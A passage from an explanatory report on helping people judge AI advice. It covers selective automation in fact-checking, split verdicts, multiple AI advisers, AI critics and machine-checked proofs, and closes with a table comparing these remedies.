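In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability (*x*) on the screen. They could search the web, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer. The curve *V*(*x*) shows how often people were right at each value of *x*. When the AI was unsure (*x* = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%. But when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by copying the AI.

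Under the best policy, the designer compares *V*(*x*) with the AI's own accuracy for each statement and lets people decide only if *V*(*x*) is higher. The AI therefore decides every statement outside the range from 0.33 to 0.69, and people decide the rest.

The shape of the curve also shows whether people need to see the AI's probability. Suppose half of the statements have an *x* of 0.4 and half have an *x* of 0.6. People who see the exact values have an accuracy equal to the average of *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.6), while people who learn only that the average is 0.5 have an accuracy of *V*(0.5). The exact values help at the ends of the curve, where it bends upwards. They make little difference where it is almost straight, and this curve was nearly flat in the middle range.

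The second stage tested five policies on new participants, who each judged eight statements per policy. The times below are averages over all statements, including those no one saw.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
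| People, with one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without the probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The predictions were close. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did 1.6 percentage points better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

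Selective automation saved more than half of the human time and was more accurate than having people decide every statement with the AI's help. It saved time by sending people fewer statements, since they still spent about 44 seconds on each one. But the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time and took no human time. Compared with full automation, the policy in which people didn't see the probability took about 19 minutes of human work for each additional correct answer. That much work might be worthwhile for a newspaper correcting a serious accusation, but it is hard to justify for a trivia website.

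People lost accuracy mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would raise it by 0.1. An earlier study of professional radiologists found that they gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident. Training that helps amateurs might therefore do little for specialists.

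The researchers also used the curve to estimate the effect of a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of them to people, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people made every decision while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. This calculation assumes that people would do as well on the statements where Sol had low confidence as they did on those where GPT-4o had low confidence, but statements that are hard for a better model may be harder for people too. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, since 12 of 20 apparent mistakes the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

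This policy depends on knowing how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. In the experiment, that information came from a database with known answers. A company would have to keep checking a random sample of the automated decisions, or it might not notice when the AI's confidence stopped matching its accuracy. The policy also accepts many errors near the boundary. When the AI gives a statement a 70% chance of being true, it is wrong about three times in ten, and the policy lets it decide only because people did no better.

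### Splitting advice into parts

Splitting advice into parts helps only if the parts are easier to check than the whole. The doctor who asked a chatbot about clarithromycin, for example, could check its answer more easily if each claim came with its own source. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested a split whose parts were no easier to check. In their experiment, 240 people judged whether 16 used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of them saw only the AI's overall verdict. The others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on specifications such as mileage.

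With the separate verdicts, people accepted more correct advice (74.7% compared with 69.8%) but also overrode less wrong advice (35.8% compared with 41.9%). Their overall accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The whole effect came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, the share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict changed almost nothing. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement did not indicate that its advice was right. Participants got no feedback, so they could not learn this. Agreement may be a good sign in other systems, but here both verdicts came from the same model, which could repeat a mistake.

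A verdict of "reasonable" based on the photographs is no easier to check than the overall verdict, because the buyer still has to know what such a car should cost. It would be more useful for the AI to split its verdict into the prices of similar cars, which the buyer could look up, and the amount it deducted for a dent.

### Asking several advisers

Someone who can't judge one adviser may find it easier to compare several. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a majority of them is right 78% of the time, and with five advisers this rises to 84%. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time, and the person has more advice to read.

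Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people one, three or five AI advisers, each 70% accurate. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Each person made 50 predictions on one of these tasks, first alone and then with advice. With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on incomes and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on dating, but accuracy did not rise significantly on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

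People were again more likely to follow advisers who agreed with each other. When three advisers unanimously and correctly contradicted someone's guess about income, the person switched 90% of the time, compared with 46% when the advisers were divided. But when the person was right and the majority was wrong, the person kept their answer only 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% against a divided one. Following agreement was partly sensible because, unlike in the used-car verdicts, it was often a sign that the advice was right. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

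The number of advisers didn't significantly affect how much people felt AI had reduced the burden of deciding. The interface required them to read every adviser's explanation and answer a question about it, so a panel of five involved five times as much of this work as a single adviser. A system that counted the votes and showed one explanation from each side would take less reading, but Tsuchiya and Baba didn't test one.

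### AI critics

A critic is an AI that points out possible errors in a piece of work, so that a person can check a few specific places instead of all of it. Suppose a critic examines the analyst's 100 figures and flags six of the ten wrong ones and nine of the 90 right ones. Checking the 15 flagged figures for five minutes each takes 75 minutes. If the checks confirm all six errors, and catching each one early saves 100 minutes, the net saving is 525 minutes. Checking every figure without the critic would take 500 minutes and find eight errors, for a net saving of 300 minutes.

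False alarms reduce this advantage. If the critic flagged 60 of the correct figures instead of nine, the net saving would fall to 270 minutes. A long list of invented problems may also lead people to stop reading before they reach a real one.

Two older experiments at OpenAI suggest that AI critics can help people find errors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that critiques written by a language model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a critic trained to find errors in code. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so they contributed mostly by discarding false alarms.

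In the face-matching experiment with delayed advice, the AI acted much like a critic of people's first answers, and the results show that a critic can't help with mistakes it shares with the person it is checking. A critic based on the same model as the writer is especially likely to share the writer's mistakes.

### Proofs that a computer can check

For some work, a computer can do all the checking. A programmer states a property in a formal language, for example that a program never reads memory it shouldn't. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program has this property, and a separate program, the proof checker, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the ones before. The proof can be thousands of lines long and unreadable, and it doesn't matter who wrote it or how convincing it sounds.

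Such proofs used to take so much expert labour that few projects could produce them. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write some of these proofs, which reduces the labour needed.

A person still has to judge whether the stated property is the right one. Suppose a proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as the program does only one thing at a time. That rules out a class of faults, which no amount of ordinary testing could do. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or a program that does several things at once, or show that the program gives the right answers.

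People can easily state a property that is true but too weak. Suppose the analyst wants a proof that the program copying sales records works properly, and an AI proves that the copy always contains as many records as the original. A program that replaced every amount with zero would meet that condition. "Every record in the copy is identical to its original" is much better, but a program that satisfied it would still copy a figure that somebody had typed in wrongly. The analyst can read either statement in seconds, but needs to know what can go wrong to notice what it leaves out.

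A formal proof lets a reviewer check a statement of what a program should do instead of the program itself. This saves a lot of work when the statement is short, but a full description of what an accounting system should do might be as hard to review as the system. Many questions have no formal statement at all, and a proof checker cannot establish facts such as whether a patient still takes simvastatin.

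### Comparing the remedies

The table compares each remedy with ordinary advice in the experiments above, except in the last two rows.

| Remedy | Tested on | Wrong advice | Good advice | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Matching faces | No clear change | Less benefit from it | Advice to read on 27% of cases |
| Advice only after disagreement | Matching faces | Rejected more often when shown, but shared errors missed | Rejected less often | Second decision on about 15% of cases |
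| Questions about assumptions | Reviewing AI plans and drafts | Accepted less often | Unclear | No increase in load |
| Disclaimer | Logic questions, estimates | Followed less often on logic questions | No clear loss | One more sentence to read |
| Highlighted uncertainty | Logic questions, estimates | Followed less often on logic questions | Adopted less fully on estimates | Highlighting to interpret |
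| Withheld conclusion | Logic questions, estimates | Followed less often | Ignored more often on estimates | Significantly more time |
| AI abstention | Personal finance | Not tested | Accepted more often by self-rated experts | Lower load for self-rated experts only |
| Selective automation | Checking facts | Nobody can catch it in automated cases | Nobody can reject it in automated cases | Less than half the time |
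| Separate verdicts | Used-car prices | Followed more often | Rejected less often | Two more verdicts to read |
| Three advisers | Income, reoffending, dating | Followed more often if unanimous | Accepted more often if unanimous | No clear change in reported burden |
| AI critics | Summaries, computer code | More errors found | Some false alarms | Depends on the number of false alarms |
| Machine-checked proof | Software | Ruled out, for the stated property | Accepted if the proof is valid | Property still needs human judgment |

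The remedies can't be ranked from these results, because the tasks and the quality of the advice differed too much. The advice was bad about half the time where the disclaimer was tested, while the face-matching AI was wrong on fewer than one pair in 13. A remedy that makes people more suspicious will look much better where the advice is often bad than where it is usually right.

Most of the experiments also used short, separate decisions and gave people nothing else to do. Some had people review a draft or read code, which is closer to office work, but none of the tests of human behaviour involved monitoring a continuous process. Some remedies would probably work worse for that kind of monitoring. A pilot who had to choose a course before seeing a collision warning would lose the seconds that the warning was supposed to provide, and an air traffic controller who received only the conflicts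 that a computer couldn't resolve might know too little about the surrounding traffic to resolve them.
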